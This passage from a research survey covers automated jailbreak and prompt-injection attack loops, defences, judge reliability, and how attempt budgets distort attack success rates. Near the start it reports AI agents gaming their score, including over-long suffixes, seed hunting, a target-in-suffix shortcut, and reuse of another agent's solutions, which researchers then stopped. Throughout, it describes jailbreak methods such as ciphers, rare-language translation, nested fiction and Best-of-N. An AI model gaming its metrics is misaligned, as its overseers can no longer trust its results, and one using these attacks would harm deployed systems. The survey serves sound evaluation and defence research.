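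The agents also needed supervision. *Claudini* describes the loop as running without a human, but the researchers could step in if an agent gamed the score or got stuck. In one run, Claude ran out of legitimate improvements and began using longer suffixes than the rules allowed, searching for lucky random seeds, and starting each attempt from the previous best suffix. The training loss fell sharply, but the gains did not carry over to held-out targets.

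The GPT-5.5 agent found a shortcut that testing on held-out targets could not reveal. The suffix was longer than the target, so the agent's optimiser could start the search with the target already in the suffix. The optimiser reached a held-out loss of 0.04, the lowest of any agent, but against Meta-SecAlign it did worse than the best tuned published method. The researchers told the agent to stop using the shortcut and left the version that used it out of the main comparison. In another run, the GPT-5.5 agent found that a Claude agent was using the same processors and tried to build on the Claude agent's solutions. The researchers stopped the run and resumed it from an earlier point.

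### Autoresearch on production agents

Autoresearch doesn't require access to a model's internals. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, used it to attack Claude Code and Codex as black boxes, with each product running three different models. Their system, AHA, looks for explanations of why attacks work. Before it writes an attack, it has to state a hypothesis about the weakness and say what evidence would refute it. It then runs the attack in a sandbox and compares the agent's actions with the hypothesis. AHA keeps an explanation if it has at least three confirmations, including one from a successful attack, and if

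(confirmations + 1) / (conclusive tests + 2) ≥ 0.6

Three confirmations in four tests give 0.67, which is enough, but three in five give only 0.57.

After the search, AHA writes one attack for each held-out task, with no feedback or second attempt. Its average ASR was 47.0% across 18 combinations of benchmark, model and product. The best rival search method, an adapted version of AutoRISE, averaged 32.8%. However, the attacks that came with the benchmarks averaged 37.0% without any search, so they are the harder comparison:

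| Benchmark | AHA | Adapted AutoRISE | Benchmark's own attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard | 76.1% | 54.1% | 60.0% |
| AgentDyn | 22.6% | 6.3% | 8.0% |
| DTap | 42.2% | 38.1% | 42.9% |

AHA also used stronger models for its research, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, while the rival methods generated their attacks with Qwen-3.7-Max. When Mao and colleagues reran AHA with the Qwen model against DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code, its ASR fell from 85.6% to 70.0% on AgentHazard, from 37.5% to 33.9% on AgentDyn, and from 59.2% to 53.1% on DTap. It still matched or beat the four rival methods in that comparison, which left out AutoRISE, but it was clearly ahead only on AgentDyn.

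### Should every defence have to survive such a loop?

Panfilov, Romov and colleagues argue that autoresearch should be the minimum test for any new defence, and that a defence which fails it has no credible claim to robustness. Adaptive attacks have broken many defences that did well on fixed tests. Researchers have long known to tailor attacks to the defence, but doing so takes skill and effort, which agents greatly reduce. The Claudini agents ran on subscriptions costing between $20 and $200, plus five data-centre processors per run.

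Current practice often falls well short of this. The survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) covers 14 papers that evaluate defences for AI research tools and finds almost no attempts to optimise an attack against a known defence. Mao and colleagues turned AHA's explanations into patches, which lowered the ASR on AgentHazard by 41 points, to 35%. But they measured this by replaying attacks AHA had already written, so it is unclear how well the patches would work against attacks found by a new search.

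*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which shares five authors with the earlier Claudini paper, tests its own defence in this way. The defence adds learned gates to a model to control how much each of its components attends to text from untrusted sources. GPT-5.6 Sol spent 50 rounds writing optimisers to break the defence on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model. The agent could read the model's parameters and the gate values, but it couldn't change the six development cases, the computing budget or the definition of success. The researchers then picked one of its optimisers and ran it on separate test cases.

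On InjecAgent, a prompt injection benchmark, this optimiser needed about 3 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per case to reach a 50% ASR against the new defence, and less than a third of that against either the undefended model or the same model trained with SecAlign. With the full budget of 10¹⁷ operations, it succeeded on 90% of cases against the new defence, 95% against the undefended model and 100% against SecAlign. A pass-or-fail test based on these results would reject both defences and would not show that the new one made attacks need about three times as much computation, so a curve of ASR against computation is more useful. The best black-box attackers trained with RL-Hammer reached an ASR of 10% against the new defence, compared with 85% against SecAlign and 97% against the undefended model.

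Surviving the loop is weaker evidence about a defence than failing it, because the search may have been poor. On Llama-2-7B, for example, plain GCG does better than Claudini's version 82, so a test using only version 82 would have missed the stronger attack. Similarly, Shilov and colleagues found that an RL-Hammer attacker trained directly against their defence reached only 3%, while the 10% came from one trained against SecAlign. They suspect that the first attacker succeeded too rarely in training to learn much. A sensible minimum test would therefore also include well-tuned published attacks and attacks developed against other defences. Even then, as Shilov and colleagues acknowledge, no finite set of tests can establish that a system is secure.

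Only the developers of closed models can run the white-box version of the test on them, which also limits its use. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark of defences for AI agents, uses black-box attacks instead and cites an experiment in which an adapted version of TAP outperformed GCG. Outside testers could run a black-box loop like AHA on closed models, but they would need a judge to score the attacks.

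## How judges decide that an attack succeeded

Claudini's optimisers are easy to score because a computer can check whether the target produced the chosen tokens. A request for a phishing email has no single correct answer, so a person or a program must judge whether the reply fulfils the request. In most studies, software does nearly all of this judging, and the attack success rate includes its mistakes.

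### Four kinds of judge

The simplest judge searches a reply for stock refusal phrases and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. AutoDAN uses this check to decide when to stop searching. The check takes almost no compute, but it also counts irrelevant replies and gibberish as successes if they contain none of the listed phrases.

Trained classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. HarmBench's classifier, which AgenticRed uses, is a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. It takes the request and the reply as input and outputs "yes" or "no" to indicate whether the attack succeeded.

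Many teams instead give a general-purpose language model a rubric, or written grading instructions. The StrongREJECT rubric, for example, gives a refusal 0 and any other reply (s + c − 2)/8, where s and c are ratings from 1 to 5 for specificity and convincingness. A detailed phishing email that would fool nobody might get a 4 for specificity and a 2 for convincingness, so its score would be (4 + 2 − 2)/8 = 0.5. A study that counts only scores above 0.5 as successes would record a failure, but one more point for either quality would make it a success.

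The score needed to count as a success varies between studies. PAIR's and TAP's own judges rate replies from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counts. *TRAP* (Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) counts scores of 7 or higher, both for its own attack and for the attacks it is compared with.

Researchers check automated judges against people, but people also need a definition of success. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) had people grade replies from 1 to 5 and counted partial compliance or anything above it as harmful. Malicious code that wouldn't run could still count, because the labels recorded whether the model tried to comply. Another team could reasonably count the same reply as a failed attack.

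### One set of attacks, three judges

Changing the judge can turn a ranking of attacks upside down. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, three small open-weight models, using the same 50 AdvBench requests each time. They scored the results with a list of refusal phrases, with a classifier that had learned from people's choices between pairs of answers, and with Qwen3-30B applying the StrongREJECT rubric. These are the average success rates across the three models:

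| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Repeated rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Examples of harmful answers | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
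| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The translation attack puts each request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, then translates the replies into English. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases according to the list of refusal phrases and in 4 according to the rubric judge. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final replies from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which isn't a refusal but doesn't help anyone commit a crime.

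The rubric judge was sometimes more lenient than the classifier. It counted 56 successes for DeepInception where the classifier counted none, and 79 for the persuasion attack where the classifier counted 10. The persuasion attack's first place under the rubric is somewhat suspect because the judge, Qwen3-30B, also wrote that attack's prompts. No one has checked the judge's verdicts here against independent labels.

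In a second experiment, the team sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 without any attack, 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software that ran the model. In the main test, each unchanged request had received one reply, and Llama 2's success rate was zero under all three judges. With 100 replies per request, the rate rose to 100% when judged by refusal phrases, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the rubric.

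Some replies without refusal phrases were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. After an informal reading, one of the researchers estimated the true success rate at about 42%. More than half of the apparent 100% was therefore probably an artefact of the judge. The rest suggests a real weakness, since a model that refuses a request once may still answer it on a later try.

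### Judges against human labels

When two judges disagree, at least one may be wrong, or they may be applying different definitions. Finding out requires human labels for the same replies. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, ran four automated judges on 596 replies from HarmBench, each of which three people had already labelled. Precision is the share of the judge's successes that people also called harmful, and recall is the share of the harmful replies that the judge found. Together they determine the success rate that each judge would report:

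| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The three language models in the table are small, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so better judges are possible. *DoubtProbe* (2026), which presents a defence against jailbreaks, reports an agreement score of 0.983 between GPT-4o and the majority of three human experts. But a judge that works well on some replies may do badly on others. *ATTCK-R* tested three judges on 279 labelled conversations and reports F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 86% for GPT-OSS-20B, 66% for GPT-4o-mini and 62% for Qwen3-8B.

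Schwinn and colleagues report the most pessimistic results. They collected 6,642 human labels for replies from four open-weight models under five attacks. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four specialised safety judges were right only slightly more than half the time. The sample was unusually difficult, however, because the team saved money by asking people to label only the replies that another automated judge had already accepted. This removed most of the flat refusals, which any judge can recognise. The result is therefore weak evidence about a judge's accuracy on all replies, but it does cast doubt on the replies that studies count as successes.

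Gao also added harmless framing text around harmful replies without changing their content. At least one of four additions changed the verdict from harmful to harmless in 57% to 100% of cases, depending on the language-model judge, compared with 3.4% for the classifier. However, an attack that used the classifier's own parameters reversed 21 of 30 verdicts. A target model that surrounds its harmful answers with polite disclaimers could therefore look safer to a language-model judge than it is.

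### How errors distort the success rate

Judge errors would do little damage to comparisons if they moved every rate by the same amount. In general they don't, as Chouldechova and colleagues show with a short derivation. Let α be the true success rate. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of successful attacks that the judge accepts, which is the same as recall. Let FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of failed attacks that it accepts. The judge's successes consist of TPR × α real ones and FPR × (1 − α) false ones, so

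expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

A judge can be equally accurate on two models and still make one look much easier to break. Suppose each model faces 100 attacks, of which 50 actually succeed. On model A, the judge counts 38 of the 50 successes and 8 of the 50 failures as successful, so the reported success rate is 46%. On model B, it counts 45 of the successes and 15 of the failures as successful, so the reported rate is 60%. The judge makes 20 mistakes on each model, so its accuracy is 80% on both.

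Chouldechova and colleagues cite a similar case with real models. A team found that Claude 2.1 had a distinctive safe behaviour, which both a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge often mistook for compliance. The judges rarely made this mistake on other models. Their error rates can also differ between attacks, for example if one attack tends to produce confused replies that a judge misreads.

AgenticRed's human check shows how much the true success rate matters. Yuan and colleagues took 200 pairs of request and reply from their results, including 151 that the HarmBench classifier had accepted. Five people labelled every pair, and the majority decided. Against those labels, the classifier had a precision of 0.91, a recall of 0.93 and a specificity of 0.75. The specificity means that it correctly rejected 75% of failed attacks, so its false positive rate was 0.25. It wrongly accepted 13 replies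 and wrongly rejected 10. These errors almost cancelled out, so the sample's success rate was 75.5% according to the classifier and 74% according to people.

They would not cancel out for a model that is hard to attack. As an illustration, suppose that only 5% of attacks on some model really succeed, and that the judge has the recall and specificity from AgenticRed's check. Then

expected ASR = 0.93 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.95 ≈ 0.28

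The judge would report a success rate of about 28%, and only about one in six of the attacks it counted as successful would have actually succeeded. These figures are not an estimate for any actual model. The judge's specificity was measured on only 52 failed attacks, and a robust model would give many flat refusals, which are easier to judge. Still, a judge accurate enough to show that a weak model fails often can be too inaccurate to measure how rarely a strong model fails.

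### When the judge guides the search

In an evolutionary search, the judge's verdicts often serve as the fitness score during the attack, as well as grading the replies afterwards. If the judge wrongly marks a rambling reply as harmful, the prompt that produced it scores as well as one that really worked, and the search breeds from both. Over many generations, the search can get better at finding prompts whose replies are wrongly marked as harmful.

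In an example from outside red teaming, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated optimiser that was improving another model's instructions while a judge scored that model's explanations. The judge put a lot of weight on certain keywords, and the optimiser exploited this by having the model begin every explanation with boilerplate full of them. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the boilerplate added nothing of substance. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that an attacker model did more of this kind of cheating, and produced simpler attacks, when its rewards came from a single detector than when they came from judges with varied rubrics.

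Repeated attempts can inflate the measured success rate even when the search learns nothing about the judge. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of failed replies. If its mistakes are independent, an attack that fails on all 50 tries at each goal would still be recorded as achieving about 39.5% of its goals (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Real mistakes tend to cluster on particular requests, so the actual figure could be quite different.

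In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, the Best-of-N attack had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after they corrected for the judge's precision. Best-of-N makes random changes to the characters of a request and can try up to 10,000 times. They also found no consistent rise in human-rated harmfulness while several of the attacks were being optimised.

Gains from such a search can still be real. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) optimised an attack against a judge and then had people check the replies the judge had accepted. The corrected success rates were lower, especially on a more robust model, but still clearly higher than those of the method it started from. AgenticRed's precision of 0.91 also suggests that most of its successes were real.

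AgenticRed's headline rates nevertheless show the effect of searching with the judge. If a judge with a recall of 0.93 graded one reply per goal, it would report a success rate of about 93% on average even if every attack worked. AgenticRed reported 96% to 100% on the open-weight models it searched against. Sampling error in the recall estimate could explain part of the difference, but the systems can also keep trying until the judge accepts a reply, so their final replies are not a representative sample of successful ones.

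### Second judges, panels and corrections

An obvious remedy is to use one judge to guide the search and another to calculate the final rate. Yuan and colleagues did this when they rescored AgenticRed's replies with StrongREJECT. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *REPRO*, used Qwen3-8B for both, and they openly acknowledge the consequences. Their evolutionary attack reached 100% on all 36 models they tried, but each search stopped when Qwen3-8B judged a reply successful. The 100% therefore means that every search eventually produced a reply that Qwen3-8B accepted.

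Alotaibi and Ahmed then had GPT-4 and Mistral-Small grade 365 saved replies. Qwen3-8B accepted 237 of these, and GPT-4 rejected 54 of the 237, or 23%. GPT-4 accepted only 6 replies that Qwen3-8B had rejected. The counts printed for the three pairs of judges are consistent only if Qwen3-8B accepted the most replies, followed by Mistral-Small with 223 and GPT-4 with 189. Alotaibi and Ahmed, however, describe the disagreements in reverse and conclude that Qwen3-8B is the stricter judge. GPT-4 could be wrong in some of the 54 cases, and a search guided by GPT-4 might also have reached 100% after more attempts. Still, the check gives no reason to think that the original judge understated the attack's success.

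Agreement among the judges also varied by target. All three gave the same verdict on 97% of the AdvBench replies from GPT-4o-mini but on only 61% of those from Grok 4.1 Fast, with 33 replies in each sample. A single accuracy figure would hide that difference, so Chouldechova and colleagues want a judge's performance reported separately for each target and each attack.

Some teams use a panel of judges, as in EvoSynth and AutoRISE, which each take the majority verdict of three models. That helps when the judges make different mistakes, but Schwinn and colleagues found that they often make the same ones. On some requests their four judges were almost unanimous and still disagreed with people. One judge was right 54% of the time overall but only 17% of the time on replies that the other three all got wrong.

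With enough human labels, a researcher can correct the rate instead of replacing the judge. Solving the earlier formula for the true rate gives

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5 for model A and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5 for model B, so the false difference disappears. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to estimate the two error rates from a human-labelled sample and calculate a confidence interval for the result.

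The correction is unreliable when the judge is poor. If TPR is 0.6 and FPR is 0.5, the formula divides by 0.1, so an error of two points in the measured rate becomes an error of twenty points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability, and notes that reusing error rates for another model assumes that the judge errs equally often on both models. Optimising attacks against the judge is likely to break that assumption. Putting AgenticRed's 96% into the formula with the error rates from its human check gives an impossible true rate of 104%.

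Gao suggests a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. This needs labels only for the replies that the judge accepted, but precision changes with the true success rate, so it has to come from the same target and attack as the reported rate. In the illustration with a true rate of 5%, multiplying the reported 28% by AgenticRed's precision of 0.91 would give 26%.

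### How useful the answers are

Even a careful judge may not know whether a specific, convincing recipe is correct. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, avoided this problem by using multiple-choice questions with known answers, mostly about biology. The Anthropic team applied 28 jailbreaks to the questions and measured how much accuracy each Claude model lost. For each jailbreak and benchmark, they used the most successful of ten ways of asking.

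When jailbroken, the smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy. Opus 4.6, with its thinking effort set to the maximum, lost 7.7%. Much of the difference came from jailbreaks that put the question into a cipher, which the weaker models often failed to decode. Accuracy fell more on questions that needed a lot of reasoning than on those that mainly tested knowledge. Across all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the most demanding benchmark and 12.0% on the least demanding.

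StrongREJECT was partly a response to jailbreaks that got a model to comply but produced nothing of value. These results suggest that such empty successes are less reassuring as models improve. The results don't show how much the models would help with a real attack, because picking the right answer from a list is much easier than carrying out a project. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, some of the same jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by an average of 40%.

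## How the number of attempts changes the rate

Even with a perfect judge, two teams can report very different success rates for the same attack on the same model if one makes more attempts. An ASR is usually the share of goals for which at least one attempt succeeded, so extra attempts can't lower it and often raise it a lot.

### From one attempt to many

Suppose that each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is

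1 − (1 − p)^K

An attack that works 1% of the time sounds nearly harmless, but with 392 attempts it has a 98% chance of succeeding.

The average success rate over all goals isn't enough to predict the best-of-K rate. For example, two models could both have a one-shot ASR of 2%, but on model A every goal has a 2% chance of success at each attempt, while on model B 2% of the goals always succeed and the rest never do.

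| | One attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| Model B | 2% | 2% | 2% |

A one-shot test can't tell these models apart, although a persistent attacker would find model A far easier to exploit.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found a milder version of this with two real defences. They made 100 attempts at each of 100 goals against Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model. SAGE, which tells the model to assess each request before answering it, stopped 99.8% of the attempts, and a separate classifier that screens requests stopped 95.6%. Yet the attacker achieved 12 goals against SAGE and 10 against the classifier. About 20 attempts got past SAGE and about 440 got past the classifier, but most of the 440 were repeat successes on the same few goals. With SAGE, the model also makes a new, somewhat random safety decision on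 each attempt, so an attacker can keep trying until one succeeds.

### Best of 392 against one

The figure of 392 attempts comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise. The study that made the comparison introduced Generation Exploitation, which leaves the request unchanged and varies settings such as the temperature. This method sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in total, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG optimised its prompt for 500 steps per goal, and the judge then saw one response to that prompt. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the study reported an ASR of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG.

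A fairer test would have sampled a response to 392 of the 500 prompts that GCG produced during its run. According to *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), generating the single response takes less than 0.01% of GCG's computation at its default settings, so generating 392 responses of the same length would take less than 4%.

Chouldechova and colleagues then checked whether the settings themselves made the model easier to attack. They sampled 49 responses per request under each setting. On the 13B model, the one-shot ASR stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate climbed as the temperature rose. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed, but gave a small chance of success to others that had almost never succeeded. This made the model more like A and less like B in the earlier example. On the 7B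 model, the one-shot rate also rose, so the settings themselves did make that model somewhat easier to attack.

In their last experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. On the same model and requests, an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks had reported 88% for the best one, also with about 50 attempts, and below 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, but Chouldechova and colleagues expect those judges to agree on most responses.

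The 83% is a poor estimate of how often Llama 2 gives dangerous help. Some of the 160 requests are innocuous, like the one about dating apps, and text sampled at such a high temperature is often erratic, which can lead a judge to misclassify it. Still, the result is a useful baseline for new attacks. An attack that reports a best-of-50 rate should clearly beat 50 plain repetitions of the request, or preferably 50 tries with Best-of-N, which randomly changes the text each time.

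### Two conditions for comparing rates

Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to a medical trial. A new drug's two-year survival rate may be higher than an old drug's three-year rate, but that does not show that the new drug is better. An ASR, like a survival rate, estimates an underlying quantity, and they set two conditions for comparing such estimates.

The first condition for comparing attack success rates is conceptual coherence, which means that the underlying quantities must be worth comparing. The chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts is not worth comparing with the chance of succeeding in one attempt, however precisely a team measures them. Comparisons between kinds of harm often fail this condition too. If a model complies with more requests for adult content than for hate speech, the adult content requests may simply have been easier. The comparison would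 make sense if both sets of requests came from what real users ask.

The second condition, measurement validity, requires each ASR to accurately measure its underlying quantity. Judge errors can violate this condition, especially when they differ between models, and so can badly chosen requests. The comparison of 17 jailbreaks reported an ASR above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for political requests that OpenAI supposedly forbade. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests against OpenAI's policy and found that one clearly asked for something forbidden, seven were borderline, and two were acceptable. Many only asked whether the model could do something, such as write campaign emails, without giving the details needed to do it.

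They recommend specifying what counts as success, which population of goals the test represents, and what resources the attacker has, so that it is clear what the rate measures. The usual labels, such as "Top-1", aren't precise enough. Suppose one template works on goals 1 to 4 out of ten, and another works on goals 3 to 6. Each has an ASR of 40%, but an attacker who tries both achieves 60%. GPTFuzzer uses "Top-1" for the rate of the single best template, while the comparison of 17 jailbreaks uses it for the combined rate.

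### Predicting the rate for larger budgets

A team that saves all its responses can calculate the ASR for every smaller budget without running the attack again. If M attempts at a goal produced k successes, the chance that a random N of them include at least one success is

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 successes in 100 attempts, for example, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 19%. Averaging over the goals gives the ASR for N attempts.

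The result describes a real attacker only if the attempts differ from one another. Zhang and colleagues, who use this formula in their study of defences, found that in some of their early data, a hundred attempts were essentially one attempt repeated a hundred times, because the prompt was fixed and the target ran at a temperature of 0. They now recommend checking how many of the responses are distinct. A low number doesn't always indicate a mistake, since a filter that blocks every attempt may return the same message each time.

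Predicting the rate beyond M attempts requires an assumption about the goals. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the success probabilities of different goals follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large budgets this gives

ASR(N) ≈ 1 − [1 − ASR(n)] × (n/N)^α

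where n is the number of attempts per goal already made, N is the larger number of interest, and α comes from fitting the distribution to the observed successes. Suppose an attack has achieved 60% of its goals after 100 attempts each, and α is 0.3. Ten times as many attempts would halve the share of goals still unachieved, so the formula predicts 80% after 1,000 attempts and 90% after 10,000. A larger α means a faster rise. (Feng and colleagues describe this the wrong way round at one point, but their formula is clear.) The law closely matches a pattern that the inventors of Best-of-N had found by fitting curves to their data.

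Feng and colleagues tested the formula on 12 combinations of attack, target and judge, using 159 HarmBench goals. From 100 attempts per goal, they predicted the ASR after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Using each goal's observed success rate as p in 1 − (1 − p)^K gave an average error of 12 points. This method predicts too low a rate because it treats any goal with no success in the first 100 attempts as impossible.

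Which attack has the higher ASR can also depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a trained attacker called ADV-LLM had a higher one-shot ASR than random changes to the letters of the request. The random changes had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt, and after 1,000 attempts they had succeeded on 93% of the goals, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

Less is known about how well the method works on robust models. The beta distribution gives every goal some chance of success, so the predicted rate approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. That prediction would be far too high for a target like model B, on which most goals never succeed. The tests also used only two targets, and every attack eventually achieved more than 70% of the goals on both.

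### What counts as an attempt

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, gave 11 attacks the same budget of 100 calls to the target per goal. They count every response that the target generates, including refusals, responses sampled in a batch, and any that an attack uses to warm up before it starts properly. The attacks ran on 200 HarmBench goals against GPT-4o and four open-weight models from Meta and OpenAI. These are the averages for nine of them:

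| Attack | ASR | Target calls per goal |
|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 98.7% | 3.9 |
| CodeAttack | 90.7% | 8 at most |
| Best-of-N | 81.3% | 42.5 |
| TAP | 70.3% | 40.3 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 65.9% | 48.8 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 61.7% | 51.2 |
| PAIR | 60.8% | 47.8 |
| GPTFuzzer | 43.7% | 62.4 |
| AutoDAN | 27.7% | 80.4 |

CodeAttack consists of eight fixed templates that present the request as a programming task. Neither CodeAttack nor Best-of-N uses an attacker model, yet both beat the more elaborate searches except ReNeLLM. The ranking also depends on the number of calls. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP succeeded more often than Best-of-N after five calls (60.5% vs. 43.5%) but less often after 100 (91.5% vs. 96.0%).

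The table probably overstates how well the simple attacks do compared with the others. The attacker model had only 7 billion parameters, which weakens methods like TAP and PAIR. AutoDAN ran without the word probabilities that its original version relies on. The judge was Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier. Zhang and colleagues avoided such judges because these classifiers can react to harmful wording in a disguised request even when the answer contains nothing harmful. On attacks that use code, results from their judge and a classifier of this kind differed by up to 40 points.

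Counting target calls makes sense for closed models because their makers limit usage and may suspend accounts that send many suspicious requests. But it leaves out calls to the attacker model. ReNeLLM needs few target calls partly because it may rewrite a prompt several times before sending it. When He and colleagues limited attacks to 20 target calls on a second set of models, TAP made about 50 attacker calls per goal and ReNeLLM made about 19.

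Other studies count different things. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) includes attacker calls in its query counts but not calls to its panel of judges. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reports the average number of tokens per query alongside the ASR, because a long prompt costs more than a short one.

Early stopping complicates the averages further. Suppose an attack stops at its first success and has up to 100 calls per goal. It achieves eight of ten goals after five calls each and fails on the other two, making 240 calls in total. A paper could report the average number of queries as five if it counts only the successful goals, 24 if it counts every goal, or 30 if it divides the total by the number of successes.

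Stopping early also doesn't show whether a prompt would work again. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the dollar cost of finding a jailbreak that an attacker can reuse. Confirming that a jailbreak works reliably costs more than finding one that works once, so a sensible attacker screens many candidates briefly and tests only the promising ones at length.

### Measuring effort in computation

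*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring all the work in an attack by the number of arithmetic operations. It adds up the operations used by the target, the attacker model and the judge, along with any gradient calculations, and plots the ASR against the total. If one model complies on the first attempt and another on the tenth, both have an ASR of 100% after ten attempts, but attacking the second took about ten times as many operations.

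Attacks can differ greatly in how much computation they need to reach the same success rate. On a base model with no safety training, GCG, PAIR and a set of ready-made templates all reached 100% within ten steps, but GCG needed more than six times as much computation as the templates to reach 50%. Which of two models resists an attack better can also depend on the amount of computation. An ordinary version of Qwen3-4B resisted PAIR better than a version with extra safety training when the attacker had little computation, and worse when the attacker had more.

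Measuring attacks by computation can also mislead. GCG needed twenty times as much computation to reach 50% on the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters as on the one with 0.5 billion, which Ehghaghi and colleagues take as a sign of greater resistance. But the larger model has roughly 15 times as many parameters, so running it takes roughly 15 times as much computation. Most of the increase would have occurred even if the attack had needed the same number of steps on both models. Outsiders also can't calculate the computation for a closed model, because its size is usually secret. This is partly why He and colleagues prefer to count target calls.

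### The search before the test

Much of the computation behind an evolved system happens during the search, before its ASR is measured. AgenticRed runs candidate systems on goals a total of 980 times over ten generations, and each run may query the target many times. The finished system's ASR doesn't count these queries. That system also sets its own number of attempts and stops at the first success, so its 96% ASR on Llama 2 is closer to a best-of-K rate with an unstated K than to a one-shot rate.

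RedEvoAgent has a stated limit of 20 steps per goal, but this excludes the attacks that Zhang and colleagues ran to write its page of advice. A step can also involve much more work than a single query, because one of the tools RedEvoAgent can choose is GCG, which optimises a prompt on another model before the prompt reaches the target.

Whether these costs should count depends on how often the attacker reuses the system. If the search takes S queries, each attack takes q more, and the attacker pursues G goals, the cost per goal is

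q + S/G

If a search takes 100,000 queries and each attack takes another 20, the average is 2,020 queries per goal when the search is spread over 50 goals and 30 when it is spread over 10,000. Someone who downloads the finished system doesn't have to run the search, so the ASR at test time fairly describes what that person can do. But it is misleading in a comparison with PAIR, which starts from scratch on every goal.

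Choosing the best of several runs also inflates the rate. Suppose ten evolved systems all have a true success rate of 80%, and a team tests each on 50 goals. The highest of the ten scores will average about 88% by luck alone. Testing the winner again on new goals corrects for this. Yuan and colleagues tested AgenticRed's systems on other lists of requests, and the success rate stayed at 100%, so luck probably explains little of their result.

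### Reporting every variant

Most attacks have settings that somebody must choose, and papers often report only the best combination. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, published in May, propose two additional figures. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) shows how far the best setting is from the average:

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

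VSM is 0 if all settings do equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. An attack with a best ASR of 80% and a VSM of 0.8 averages 16% across its settings, while one with a best ASR of 50% and a VSM of 0.2 averages 40%. Union Coverage, the second figure, is the share of goals that at least one setting achieves.

The tests covered nine variants of PAIR, which combined three sets of instructions with one, two or three rounds of conversation. They also covered 36 variants of bijection learning, which teaches the target a cipher through examples and then sends the request in that cipher. Each test used 100 HarmBench goals.

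| Attack and target | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

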